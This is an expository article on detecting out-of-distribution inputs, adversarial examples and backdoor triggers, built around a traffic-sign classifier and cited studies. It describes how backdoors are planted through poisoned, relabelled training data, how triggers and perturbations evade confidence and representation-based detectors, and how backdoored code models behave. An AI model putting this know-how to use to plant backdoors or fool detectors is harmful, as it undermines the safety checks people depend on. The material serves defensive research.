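# Detecting backdoor triggers, adversarial examples and out-of-distribution inputs: how the three problems relate

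## What a runtime input detector does

A runtime input detector is a program that runs alongside a trained machine-learning model and decides, for each input, whether to let the model's answer through or raise an alarm. Researchers build these detectors to catch three kinds of input. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the training data, usually without hostile intent. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make the model get it wrong. A triggered input contains a trigger, which is a pattern that an attacker has secretly trained the model to react to, and a model trained this way is called a backdoored model. A clean input is an unaltered input of the kind the model was built to handle.

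Detectors for the three problems have much the same components, although the literatures are largely separate. One example, a traffic-sign classifier, is enough to show these components.

### One classifier, three incidents

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark holds about 40,000 photographs of signs in 43 classes. Researchers use it to test both OOD detectors, as in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (2025), and trigger detectors, as in *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019). Many later papers use STRIP's method as a baseline. A car might use a classifier trained on these photographs. A separate program would crop anything sign-shaped from the camera image, and the classifier would give the crop one of the 43 labels.

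If the cropping goes wrong, the classifier might receive a photograph of a cow. All 43 of its labels are signs, so it will still output the name of a sign. Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018), in *DARTS*, treated this as a security risk in its own right, because a sign classifier returns a label for any image but can only be expected to be reliable on signs. They took logos and home-made signs, added computed alterations, and got their classifier to label them as real traffic signs with high confidence.

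Next the car meets a stop sign overlaid with a faint pattern, which an attacker has computed to push the classifier towards another label without altering the model. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) includes a pair of images in which people see a stop sign both times, but the network under attack classifies the altered one as a yield sign. In that demonstration the pattern was in the image file. On a road, the attacker would have to apply the pattern to the sign itself.

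In the last incident, the stop sign has a yellow Post-it note on it, and this time the attacker has tampered with the model. *BadNets* (2017), an early demonstration of backdoors, describes how to do this. The attacker adds a small yellow square to the stop signs in some training photographs, changes their labels from stop to speed limit, and trains the network on a mixture of altered and clean photographs. The resulting network, which had only three broad categories of American sign, labelled 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limits. Its average accuracy on clean photographs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained only on clean photographs, so a buyer who tested it on clean photographs would have no reason to suspect a backdoor. When the experimenters stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, the network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

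A sticker can fool a classifier without being a backdoor trigger. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and fooled an untampered classifier in all of their laboratory images and in 84.8% of the video frames they took from a moving vehicle. The stickers worked because the attackers had computed where to place them. The Post-it works because the model learned to respond to it in training, and it would probably have very little effect on a model without the backdoor.

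### Representations and class probabilities

A network of this sort is a stack of layers. The first layer computes a list of numbers from the pixels, and each later layer computes a new list from the previous one. A layer's output numbers are its activations, and together they form the representation of the image at that layer. A trigger can be conspicuous in this representation even when it can't be detected from the label. In the backdoored sign networks of *BadNets*, three groups of neurons in one of the late layers were active only when the trigger was in the image, and the trigger left the other neurons' activations unchanged.

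The last layers turn the representation into one raw number per class, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into class probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first logit rises to 6, the probability of its class rises to 0.99, because the exponential turns modest gaps between logits into large gaps between probabilities. The probabilities always sum to one, so the classifier divides the same total among the 43 signs for the cow as it does for a stop sign.

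The simplest detector uses only the largest of these numbers, the maximum softmax probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it for both tasks named in their title, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. *Igeood* (2022) gives the basic rule, which is to choose a confidence threshold $\delta$, flag the input if $\max_k p_k \le \delta$, and pass it otherwise.

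### Scores, thresholds and error rates

More elaborate detectors replace the largest probability with some other number and keep the rest of the procedure. Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023) give the general form in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*. The detector computes some quantity $T(x)$ from the input $x$, such as the predicted label or the representation at a layer. It turns that quantity into a score $s(T(x))$ and flags the input if the score reaches a threshold $\tau$. High scores mean suspicion, so maximum softmax probability is negated. The operator decides what to do with flagged inputs. The sign-reading system of Sitawarin and colleagues discards low-confidence crops, on the assumption that the cropping program has found something other than a sign.

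Suppose the defender runs the sign classifier on 1,000 clean photographs and 200 photographs of things other than signs, such as cows, and counts how many in each set fall below each of two confidence thresholds. The counts here are invented.

| Input | Total | Flagged at 0.60 | Flagged at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean signs | 1,000 | 10 | 50 |
| Other things | 200 | 110 | 160 |

The false positive rate, which some papers call the false rejection rate, is the share of clean inputs that the detector wrongly flags. It is 1% at the lower threshold and 5% at the higher. The detection rate is the share of unwanted inputs that the detector flags, which is 55% and 80% at the same thresholds. Raising the threshold therefore catches more unwanted inputs but also flags more clean ones. The number of false alarms for each unwanted input caught depends on how rare unwanted inputs are. If a car's classifier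 handles 100,000 crops and ten of them are unwanted, the detector at the 0.80 threshold flags eight of the ten and about 5,000 clean crops.

Because the threshold is chosen, researchers often compare detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on it. AUROC is the probability that a random unwanted input scores as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if three clean signs have confidences of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.70, and two cows have confidences of 0.95 and 0.60, there are six cow-sign pairs. The 0.60 cow has lower confidence than all three signs, and the 0.95 cow has lower confidence than one, so four of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.67.

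A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless. If 5% of clean inputs look more suspicious than every unwanted input, and the other 95% look less suspicious than all of them, the AUROC is 0.95. But an operator who allows a false positive rate of only 1% will catch no unwanted inputs, because every alarm will come from that 5% of clean inputs. For a detector that runs continuously, the detection rate at a low false positive rate is therefore a more informative measure.

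To set the threshold, the defender scores some clean inputs, the reference data, and picks a value at which only a chosen share of them would raise an alarm. Gao and colleagues fitted a normal curve to the clean scores and used the point on it that matched the desired percentage. On traffic signs, a setting of 1% missed none of the triggered images they tried. On handwritten digits with a small square as the trigger, the detector missed 0.75% of triggered images at a 3% setting and 1.85% at a 1% setting. At a setting of 0.05% on those digits, the fitted curve put the threshold below zero, which is lower than their score can go, so the detector could never have raised an alarm.

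Xian and colleagues avoid the normal curve and prove a bound instead. Let $n$ be the number of reference inputs, $\alpha$ the false positive rate the defender will accept, and $\delta$ the accepted chance that the bound fails. (This $\delta$ has nothing to do with the confidence threshold above.) The threshold then goes at the score below which a share

$$1 - \alpha + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

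of the reference scores lie. The square root is a safety margin for having seen only $n$ inputs. With their default of 1,000 and a $\delta$ of 5%, it comes to about 0.043. A defender who will accept 5% false alarms must therefore set a threshold that fewer than 1% of the reference inputs exceed, and a guaranteed 1% would take more than 18,000 clean inputs. This is expensive, and apparently uncommon: in a comparison table in *IDEA* (2026), which presents a trigger detector for software agents that operate graphical interfaces, none of the six other detectors came with a bound of this kind as published. (The table leaves out the method of Xian and colleagues.)

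False positive rates in practice can be better than the proof guarantees. In *Kill Two Birds with One Stone!*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2025) set their detector to a 1% false positive rate and observed between 0.58% and 1.04% on fresh clean images, depending on the backdoor in the model. But those images came from the same benchmark as the reference data. Both the proof and this result assume that future clean inputs will resemble the reference inputs, and a new camera or a week of snow could make that assumption false.

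All of this controls only the false positive rate. The defender has no triggered inputs to measure, so the detection rate stays unknown until an attack comes. The test that Xian and colleagues use checks whether an input's score fits the clean distribution, without comparing the hypothesis "clean" with the hypothesis "triggered". They say that nobody can prove anything about how many triggered inputs the test will catch without some assumption about what those inputs look like. Trigger detection in this form is a lot like OOD detection.

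### Why a confident mistake passes

Maximum softmax probability is reasonably likely to work for the cow. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that it is a poor measure of confidence by itself, but that ranking inputs by it can still separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. A handwritten-digit classifier gave random noise an average probability of 91%, but clean digits mostly scored even higher, and the AUROC for telling noise from digits was 0.90. The AUROC was 0.95 for a classifier of everyday objects shown photographs of scenes.

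A confidence threshold fails when an unfamiliar input looks enough like a familiar one. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a sign reader for vehicles, with 41 classes and a confidence threshold of 0.60. The classifier had low confidence on several unfamiliar inputs, but it gave one board that belonged to none of the 41 classes a wrong label with a probability well above 0.60. The board was a blue rectangle with white text, much like the direction signs in the training data.

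With the computed pattern, the attacker's procedure works against the detector. Sitawarin and colleagues generate an adversarial example by searching for an image that is close to the original and gives the classifier a small loss for the target label. A small loss means a high probability for that label, so the search that changes "stop" to something else also raises the number the detector relies on. If the attacker stops as soon as the label flips, the two labels may be nearly tied and the threshold may catch the image, but the attacker can continue the search.

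The Post-it attack requires no search, because the backdoored network saw many training images with the yellow square and the label "speed limit", and learned that association as firmly as any other. Its confidence on the real sign is 95%, above both thresholds in the table, so a detector that looks for uncertainty doesn't flag it. A threshold of 0.96 would flag it, but would also flag every clean sign photographed in poor light.

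### Checking inputs, scanning models, filtering data

A defender can also look for backdoors before a trigger appears in an input. Someone who controls the training can filter the training set. *DeBackdoor* (2025) describes a method that groups the training inputs by the activations they produce, identifies the poisoned group, and excludes it from training. Someone who receives a finished model can scan it, for instance by computing a candidate trigger for each class that sends inputs to that class, then checking whether one of the candidates is anomalous. *CBD* (2023), which presents a model scanner, distinguishes scanning from runtime detection by timing, since the scan happens before the model goes into use, when there are no incoming inputs to examine.

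A filter judges training examples, a scanner gives one verdict on a whole model, and a runtime detector judges each input as it arrives. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. They call work done during operation online and everything else offline, and note that time often constrains only the online kind. The detector of Gao and colleagues runs the model again on several altered copies of each input. On traffic signs, with ten copies, the check took about 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for the classification itself. That may be tolerable in a car, but the check runs on every image, including the vast majority that are clean.

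Runtime detection of triggers also comes late, because the attack is already under way when the first triggered input arrives. But an alarm is evidence about the model as well as the input. If a stop sign carries a trigger, the model very likely has a backdoor that the trigger activates.

Scanning and filtering cannot help with the cow or the faint pattern, because neither exists until the model is in use, so neither leaves a trace in the training set or the weights. Fu and colleagues use this point to argue for a joint detector. Adversarial examples and triggered inputs both have to pass through the model at runtime, so a defender can look for both there. They add that the two must share one false positive setting, because the defender does not know which kind of input to expect.

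### What the defender has and lacks

The defender has usually bought or downloaded a model and can run it on any input. Defenders differ in how much of the model's internals they can inspect, and the terms for these levels of access also vary. *STEP* (2026), on backdoors in audio models, calls a defence "black-box" if it needs only the model's outputs, "gray-box" if it also needs the model's activations or parameters, and "white-box" if it needs the training data as well. Gao and colleagues' method needs only class probabilities, while Xian and colleagues' method uses the representation at one late layer and Fu and colleagues' method uses representations throughout the network.

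The defender also has some clean data. Xian and colleagues use about 1,000 inputs, and Fu and colleagues use as few as 100. Abad and colleagues call a trusted clean set a standard assumption of the literature, but they are less comfortable with defences that require clean examples from the original training set, which someone who downloads a model from a public repository will seldom have. Fresh samples of the same kind are more reasonable to ask for. In the sign example, the defender would drive around photographing signs and check by eye that they are ordinary.

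The defender does not know whether the model contains a backdoor or what the trigger would be, and has no example of a triggered input to learn from. The trigger could be a Post-it, a faint tint over the whole image, or a warping too slight for anyone to see. The defender also has no trusted copy of the model. Having one would nearly eliminate the problem, since the defender could use it instead of the suspect model, or run both and flag every input on which they disagree. Training a second model from scratch would provide something close to a trusted copy, but people who download models mostly do so because they lack the data or computing power to train their own.

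## How out-of-distribution, adversarial and triggered inputs differ

Whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD), adversarial or triggered depends on something besides the input itself. An input is OOD relative to a distribution. It is adversarial relative to a model and, usually, a nearby clean input. It is triggered relative to a tampered model and the way that model would have behaved without the tampering. For example, a photograph of a stop sign with a yellow Post-it on it is a triggered input only for a network backdoored to respond to the Post-it.

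Let $D$ be the distribution of clean inputs, and let $c(x)$ be the true label of an input $x$, meaning the label a careful person would give it. Let $f$ be the untampered model and $f^*$ the model after an attacker has tampered with it.

### Out-of-distribution inputs

The simplest definition is that an OOD input comes from some distribution $D' \neq D$. This describes the input's source rather than the input itself, since the same photograph of a stop sign could come from a German road or a film set. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) instead defines an in-distribution set $\mathcal{X}_{\text{id}}$ and counts all other inputs, $\mathcal{X} \setminus \mathcal{X}_{\text{id}}$, as OOD. That gives every input a definite status, but someone has to decide which inputs belong in the set, and nobody has a list of all the images that are normal for a sign reader.

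A cow and a snow-covered stop sign both differ from the training photographs, though in different ways. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, would call the cow a semantic shift, because it belongs to a class the model has never seen. The snow is a covariate shift: the inputs look different but the classes stay the same. Most OOD research concerns semantic shift. For a classifier with classes $1, \dots, K$, an input is then OOD if

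$$c(x) \notin \{1, \dots, K\}.$$

Researchers don't count the snowy sign as OOD because a good sign reader should read it correctly, and a detector shouldn't reject it. But this depends on the application. A hospital might want its classifier to reject any scan that deviates from the training data, even when the classifier was trained to recognise the disease. Yang and colleagues also offer a broader definition, under which an input is OOD if the model can't generalise to it or isn't meant to.

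OOD benchmarks share this ambiguity. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) points out that they don't specify which kind of shift they are meant to capture. In one standard test, the model learns from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and the detector has to reject photographs of house numbers. The two sets differ in their classes and in their general look, so a high AUROC doesn't show which difference the detector responded to.

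Except under the broader definition, whether an input is OOD doesn't depend on the model. The cow is OOD for every classifier trained on the 43 sign classes, whatever label each outputs.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example $x'$ lies within some distance $r$ of an original input $x$, and the model gets it wrong. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three different versions of "wrong" in the literature:

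- $f(x') \neq f(x)$: the model's answer changes.
- $f(x') \neq c(x)$: the answer differs from the true label of the original.
- $f(x') \neq c(x')$: the answer differs from the true label of the altered input.

The three conditions are equivalent if the model classified $x$ correctly and no alteration within distance $r$ changes the true label. Otherwise they can give different results. Suppose someone paints over a few strokes of a 30 km/h sign so that it becomes an 80 sign. If a classifier now outputs 80, the altered sign is an adversarial example under the first two conditions, even though the classifier is correct. If it still outputs 30, which is now wrong, the sign is an adversarial example only under the third. Diochnos and colleagues recommend the third condition because only it guarantees a misclassification.

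The problem seldom arises with images, because researchers choose $r$ small enough that people see the same thing before and after the change. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, similarly describes adversarial images as ones that the model puts in a new class while people still recognise the old one. Researchers often measure distance by the largest change to any single pixel.

This definition has to specify the model, because an image that fools one network may not fool another. NIST notes, however, that attackers can often compute an adversarial example on their own network and transfer it to the target. The definition also needs the nearby clean input, because otherwise any misclassified input would qualify. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "natural adversarial example" for the white side of a trailer, which a Tesla's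 vision system mistook for bright sky before a fatal crash in 2016. Nobody had altered the trailer, so under the definitions above this was an ordinary error.

### Triggered inputs

For a triggered input, the comparison is between two models. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, require that the tampered model disagrees with the untampered one on the trigger $x^*$ but almost nowhere else:

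$$f^*(x^*) \neq f(x^*) \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr_{x \sim D}\left[f^*(x) \neq f(x)\right] \leq \varepsilon$$

Here the trigger is a whole input, but in most practical attacks it is a change the attacker makes to an input, such as adding a sticker. Write $\mu(x)$ for the input $x$ with the trigger applied. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Can We Mitigate Backdoor Attack Using Adversarial Detection Methods?*, require that $f^*(x) = f(x)$ for every clean input and $f^*(\mu(x)) \neq f(x)$ once the trigger is applied. They compare the answer on the triggered input with the answer on the original, whereas Christiano and colleagues compare two models on the same input. The difference doesn't matter for a Post-it, because the untampered model still reads the sign correctly. If the trigger were a board that covered the whole sign, the untampered model would misread it too, so the change of answer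 would be little evidence of tampering.

Both definitions are awkward because they rely on $f$, the untampered model. That model may never have existed, since an attacker who poisons the training data needs to train only once. How the model would have behaved is then a slightly vague counterfactual. The backdoored sign network in *BadNets* was slightly less accurate on clean photographs than the clean network, so the two must have disagreed about some of them. Two clean training runs would also disagree on some inputs. A realistic definition therefore needs the allowance $\varepsilon$, and an input counts as triggered only if the attacker arranged the disagreement.

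### The three kinds compared

| | OOD input | Adversarial example | Triggered input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status depends on | The input and a distribution | The input, a model and usually a nearby clean input | The input, a tampered model and how the untampered model would have behaved |
| Who acts | Usually nobody | An attacker who can alter inputs | An attacker who can tamper with the model or its training, and usually also with inputs |
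| When | During use | During use | Before use, to plant the backdoor; during use, to present the trigger |
| What may change | The scene, the camera or the kind of object | The input, within a limit; never the model | Training data, training code or weights; later the input |
| Per input or fixed | No deliberate alteration | Usually computed for each input | Usually one trigger for all inputs |
| Does the true label survive? | Yes under covariate shift; under semantic shift it is not among the model's classes | Yes, by assumption | Usually yes |

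Jin and colleagues picture a model as dividing inputs into regions, one for each label, with a boundary between them. An attacker who computes an alteration for one image only needs to push that image just across the boundary. A fixed trigger has to push every image across, and the attacker can move the boundary while training the model, so triggered inputs tend to end up much further from it. Some detectors depend on this difference, but it comes from how attackers usually work, not from the definitions. An attacker altering a single image could keep searching after the label changes, and so also push that image far from the boundary.

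Whether adversarial examples and triggered inputs are special cases of OOD inputs, and whether an OOD detector should catch them, depends on the definition of OOD. Yang et al. and Karunanayake et al. both list adversarial examples as a form of covariate shift. This is reasonable, because altered images as a group follow a different distribution from unaltered ones. Most triggered inputs would qualify for the same reason. But if OOD means that the true label is missing from the model's classes, neither the faint pattern nor the Post-it makes a stop sign OOD.

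### Hard cases

A universal adversarial perturbation is one fixed pattern that makes a model misclassify most images it is added to. An attacker computes it from a sample of images, and NIST reports that the same pattern often works on networks with different designs. An adversarial patch does something similar with a printed sticker. Both resemble triggers because one alteration works on many inputs, but they are adversarial because nobody has tampered with the model. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) notes that simple pixel-pattern backdoors have the same effect as adversarial patches but leave the attacker worse off, since he has to modify the model rather than only observe it. A defender with a single suspect model may find it very hard to tell a pixel-pattern backdoor from an adversarial patch.

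Some models respond to a natural feature as if it were a trigger. A model that separates two similar species of bird, for example, may change its answer when a small feature of one species appears on the other. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) argues that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in models that nobody has tampered with. According to *EX-RAY* (2021), up to 40% of the 552 clean models in one round of a backdoor-scanning competition had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones, so the competitors raised many false alarms.

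By the definition above, such an input is not triggered, because $f^*$ and $f$ are the same model. It is an adversarial example if someone added the feature to fool the model, and an ordinary error if the feature happened to be there. In *Securing Code Understanding*, a study of models that process computer code, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that natural triggers also differ from universal perturbations, because they reflect correlations in the training data and not just a sensitivity of the model. This fits well with one of their examples, in which renaming a variable to `filename`, a word that occurs in 3.66% of the programs in the dataset, raised an insecure piece of code from sixth to second place in a search for code that reads credentials from a file. It fits less well with the name `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice`, which made a model classify defective code as sound. Chen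 and colleagues found that name by searching for whatever tokens would change the model's answer, and one of its five parts never occurs in the dataset. The search was much like an attacker's search for a universal perturbation, and the result looks more like one than like something the model learned from ordinary code.

An attacker can also choose a naturally occurring feature as the trigger. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* describes "semantic" triggers, such as a certain combination of words in a sentence or a rare colour of car, which may be present in an unaltered input. If an attacker trains a model to misclassify green cars, the model can misclassify an ordinary photograph of a green car. The photograph needn't be OOD, and it isn't an adversarial example, because nobody altered it. Only the comparison between $f^*$ and $f$ identifies it as a triggered input.

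Triggers can also be specific to each input. Jin and colleagues mention these as an exception to their rule that triggers are fixed, just as universal perturbations are an exception to the rule that adversarial perturbations vary by input. The definition still covers input-specific triggers because $\mu$ can be any function of the input, including one that computes a different pattern for each photograph. The function itself stays fixed, and the model has learned to respond to the patterns it produces. A detector that relies on the same pattern recurring across inputs can miss these triggers.

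Karunanayake and colleagues use the term adversarial OOD for an OOD input, such as a cow, that someone has altered so that it passes as normal. The usual definition of an adversarial example is little help here, since every label the classifier can give to a cow is already wrong. The attacker is trying to fool the detector, so the detector has to replace $f$ in the definition, and the attack succeeds if the detector's decision changes. The altered logos that Sitawarin and colleagues passed off as traffic signs come close to this case. In *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) carry out the attack by repeatedly changing each pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the score of an OOD input, and they raise the scores of clean inputs in the same way. When they let each pixel change by at most 8 steps on a scale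 of 255, every detector they tried except their own did no better than chance on all three pairs of datasets.

The last case is a trigger shown to a clean model. A clean model has no backdoor for a Post-it on a stop sign to activate, so a trigger detector that flags the photograph has produced a false positive. An OOD detector set to flag anything unusual might reasonably flag the same photograph. If a detector in an experiment flags every Post-it on both a backdoored and a clean model, it is detecting Post-its rather than backdoors.

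### A trigger drawn from the clean distribution

The green car was an unaltered input, but a fairly rare one. Christiano and colleagues go further in their formal game between an attacker and a defender, where the trigger $x^*$ is itself a random draw from $D$. For example, a photograph of a stop sign on a wet street might be drawn at random from a huge set of ordinary sign photographs. The attacker then changes the network so that it reads that photograph as a speed limit and behaves as before on nearly all the others.

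Now suppose a defender has a test $A$ that uses only the input and outputs 1 for an alarm. Since $x^*$ and a clean input come from the same distribution, the test's detection rate equals its false positive rate:

$$\Pr_{x^* \sim D}\left[A(x^*) = 1\right] = \Pr_{x \sim D}\left[A(x) = 1\right].$$

A test that flags 5% of clean photographs will catch the trigger 5% of the time. If the defender is equally likely to receive a clean input or the trigger, and the test flags either with probability $a$, it is right with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}a = \tfrac{1}{2}$. Its AUROC is 0.5. More reference data, a faster computer or perfect knowledge of $D$ wouldn't help.

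The detector must therefore use the model, because the two situations differ only in what the model does. On a clean input the model outputs $f(x)$, and on a triggered input it outputs an answer that $f$ would not have given. Without a copy of $f$, the defender needs another reason to expect a different answer, or some sign inside the network that it reached this answer in an unusual way. Using the model is not sufficient, since maximum softmax probability does so and still fails to flag the Post-it.

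Real triggers are usually easier to spot than this. Suppose the trigger is an object that appears in a share $p$ of clean inputs, and triggered inputs are otherwise ordinary scenes that contain it. A test that flags everything with that object has a detection rate of 100% and a false positive rate of $p$. The gap between the two rates is $1 - p$, and no input-only test can achieve a bigger one. If one clean sign in 10,000 has a yellow Post-it on it, looking for Post-its is an excellent test, but the same approach works very badly for an object that appears in a fifth of clean photographs. The test also requires the defender to know which object to look for, which in practice they don't.

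### Can anyone tell a backdoor from a natural feature?

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) makes a related argument about training data, where the defender must find the examples that an attacker has planted. It defines a feature as any function $\phi$ that takes an input and outputs 0 or 1, such as "contains cat ears". A function that outputs 1 when the trigger is present is therefore also a feature. Unless the defender assumes something about the structure of ordinary data or of the attack, they cannot distinguish the trigger from the other features that a model might learn.

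To illustrate this, they pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on the result was more likely to answer "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. Yet the altered images are fairly plausible, correctly labelled pictures of cats in hats, and a similar dataset could arise simply because people enjoy photographing cats in hats. An attacker may not need to change the training data at all. With a model trained on the original ImageNet, adding a small tennis ball to a picture can be enough to get the answer "tennis ball".

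I think this argument is right, but its conclusion is narrower than it may sound. Planted and natural hats differ in origin, but the defender sees only the dataset, which doesn't record who put the hats there. Khaddaj and colleagues support the point with examples rather than an impossibility theorem. The theorems in their paper concern the detector they then build.

Defenders do make structural assumptions, and Khaddaj and colleagues say that every existing defence relies on at least one, whether or not its designers state it. Some defences assume that the trigger is small, but a hat used as a trigger may not be. Others assume that planted examples don't improve accuracy on clean ones, but an attacker can get around this by planting examples with correct labels. Some defences come with guarantees, but these assume that common features of the clean data are enough for good accuracy. This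 seems unrealistic for real datasets, where many useful features are rare.

The most common assumption, called latent separability, is that triggered and clean inputs form distinguishable groups in representation space. Chen and colleagues provide some evidence for it. They passed 1,000 pieces of code through CodeBERT, a model for programming languages, and plotted the representations at each layer. In the backdoored model, the triggered inputs formed clear clusters in the deeper layers. In a clean model, inputs with natural triggers stayed mixed in with the rest. Planted and natural triggers can therefore produce different representations, but Khaddaj and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows a defence relies on latent separability can design a backdoor that violates it.

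Their own proposal is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average performance on examples with feature $\phi$ when exactly $k$ training examples have that feature. The strength of the feature is the gain from adding one more:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

This assumption is attractive because an attacker can't easily violate it without weakening the attack. A working backdoor must take the model from poor to good performance on triggered examples, so its strength must be large somewhere between the two. If some natural feature is stronger still, it would make a better trigger, and the defender has no reason to prefer catching the weaker one. The results of Chen and colleagues are consistent with the assumption. Planted triggers changed the answers of their three defect-detection models nearly 100% of the time,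 while the natural triggers they found did so 3% to 74% of the time.

To measure strength, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 for each of eight poisoning set-ups. In seven of them, estimated strength separated planted from clean examples with an AUROC of at least 0.97. In the eighth, where the attacker had poisoned 5% of the images, the AUROC was only 0.61. Half the dataset still contained more than enough poisoned images for the model to learn the trigger, so adding one more made no difference. With random subsets of 30%, the AUROC rose to 0.99. These calculations used the true list of planted examples to check the assumption. A practical version that worked without the list had an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.96. Removing the most suspicious examples and retraining still raised accuracy on triggered images to between 83% and 85% in all eight set-ups,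 from as low as 11% without a defence, but lowered accuracy on clean images by roughly 2 to 3 percentage points.

None of this is available to someone who has downloaded a finished model without its training data. But a runtime defender has trusted reference data, which the training-data defender lacks, and has less need to know whether a feature is planted or natural. If a tennis ball in the corner of a photograph of a dog makes the model answer "tennis ball", the answer is wrong and worth blocking, whether or not an attacker caused it. It is hard to block such errors without also rejecting photographs of tennis balls.

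## Detectors that compare internal representations with normal ones

When the backdoored sign network classifies a stop sign with a Post-it on it as a speed limit sign, a defender can compare its representation of that photograph with its representations of clean speed limit signs. These may differ even though the network gives them the same label, because the photograph still shows a red octagon with "STOP" on it. A detector based on this comparison needs some clean inputs and a way to measure how unusual a representation is. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers began using four such measures, two for adversarial examples, one for OOD inputs and one for both. Trigger detectors later used two of the four.

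### Kernel density

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, start from the idea that real images fill only a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. An adversarial change alters the model's answer without making the image a real member of the new class, so they assume it pushes the image off this surface. To detect this, they measure how densely the training images of the predicted class surround the input in the last hidden layer, where they expect the surface to have a simpler shape than in pixel space.

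Let $\phi(x)$ be the representation of $x$ at that layer, and let $X_t$ be the training images of the class $t$ that the model has predicted. The score is

$$K(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_i) \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Each training image adds nearly 1 to the sum if its representation is close to the input's, and nearly 0 if it is far away. A low total is suspicious. The bandwidth $\sigma$ determines what counts as close. If it is too small, clean inputs that fall between training images also get low totals. If it is too large, clean and abnormal inputs get similar totals.

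Kernel density can catch some confident mistakes. Feinman and colleagues ran an attack on CIFAR-10 that keeps altering the image long after the label has flipped. They measured the model's uncertainty by switching off random parts of the network and recording how much the answer varied. Only 4% of the altered images had higher uncertainty than their originals, but 98.8% had a lower density. Density can miss an altered image that ends up very near, but not on, the surface of the wrong class. They therefore combined density with uncertainty, and reached an AUROC of 0.93 on handwritten digits, 0.90 on house numbers and 0.86 on CIFAR-10. They fitted the combination to adversarial examples from the same four attacks used to test it, so these figures apply only to familiar attacks.

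### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Two points can have equally dense surroundings that are arranged differently. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a normal point and an adversarial one that each have 50 neighbours, at the same average distance and with the same kernel density. The number of neighbours grows at a different rate around each point as the distance from it increases.

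If doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours, they lie roughly along a line. If it quadruples the number, they lie on a sheet, and if it multiplies the number by eight, they fill a three-dimensional space. In general, when the number of neighbours grows from $V_1$ to $V_2$ as the radius grows from $r_1$ to $r_2$, the dimension is

$$m = \frac{\ln(V_2/V_1)}{\ln(r_2/r_1)}$$

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is this growth rate in the immediate surroundings of one point. Ma, Li and colleagues estimate it from the distances $r_1 \le \dots \le r_k$ between the input and its $k$ nearest reference inputs:

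$$\widehat{\text{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln \frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

For instance, four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an estimate of 1.7. Four neighbours at distances 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4 give 8.5, because in a high-dimensional space most neighbours are almost as far away as the farthest one. In the example with 50 neighbours, the estimates are 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

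Adversarial examples should have a high local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) because an attacker can change every pixel independently, while real images vary in far fewer ways. The altered image is also likely to have neighbours from more than one class, which together span more dimensions than the members of any single class. This argument is heuristic, and the evidence for it is experimental.

The detector computes the LID at every layer and combines the results with a logistic regression, a simple classifier that learns one weight per layer. It compares each input with only 100 randomly chosen training images and uses the nearest 20 or 30. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.99 against the strongest attack tested, compared with 0.91 for kernel density. Against the simplest attack, which alters the image in a single step, the detector scored only 0.82 and kernel density 0.65. This detector also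 learns from adversarial examples. When Ma, Li and colleagues trained it on the single-step attack alone, its AUROC against the strongest attack was still 0.93, so it doesn't need training examples from every attack.

Within a few months, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) reported in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* that LID is ineffective against adversarial examples computed on a different network. This is a serious gap, because an attacker without access to the model would have to compute them that way.

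### Mahalanobis distance

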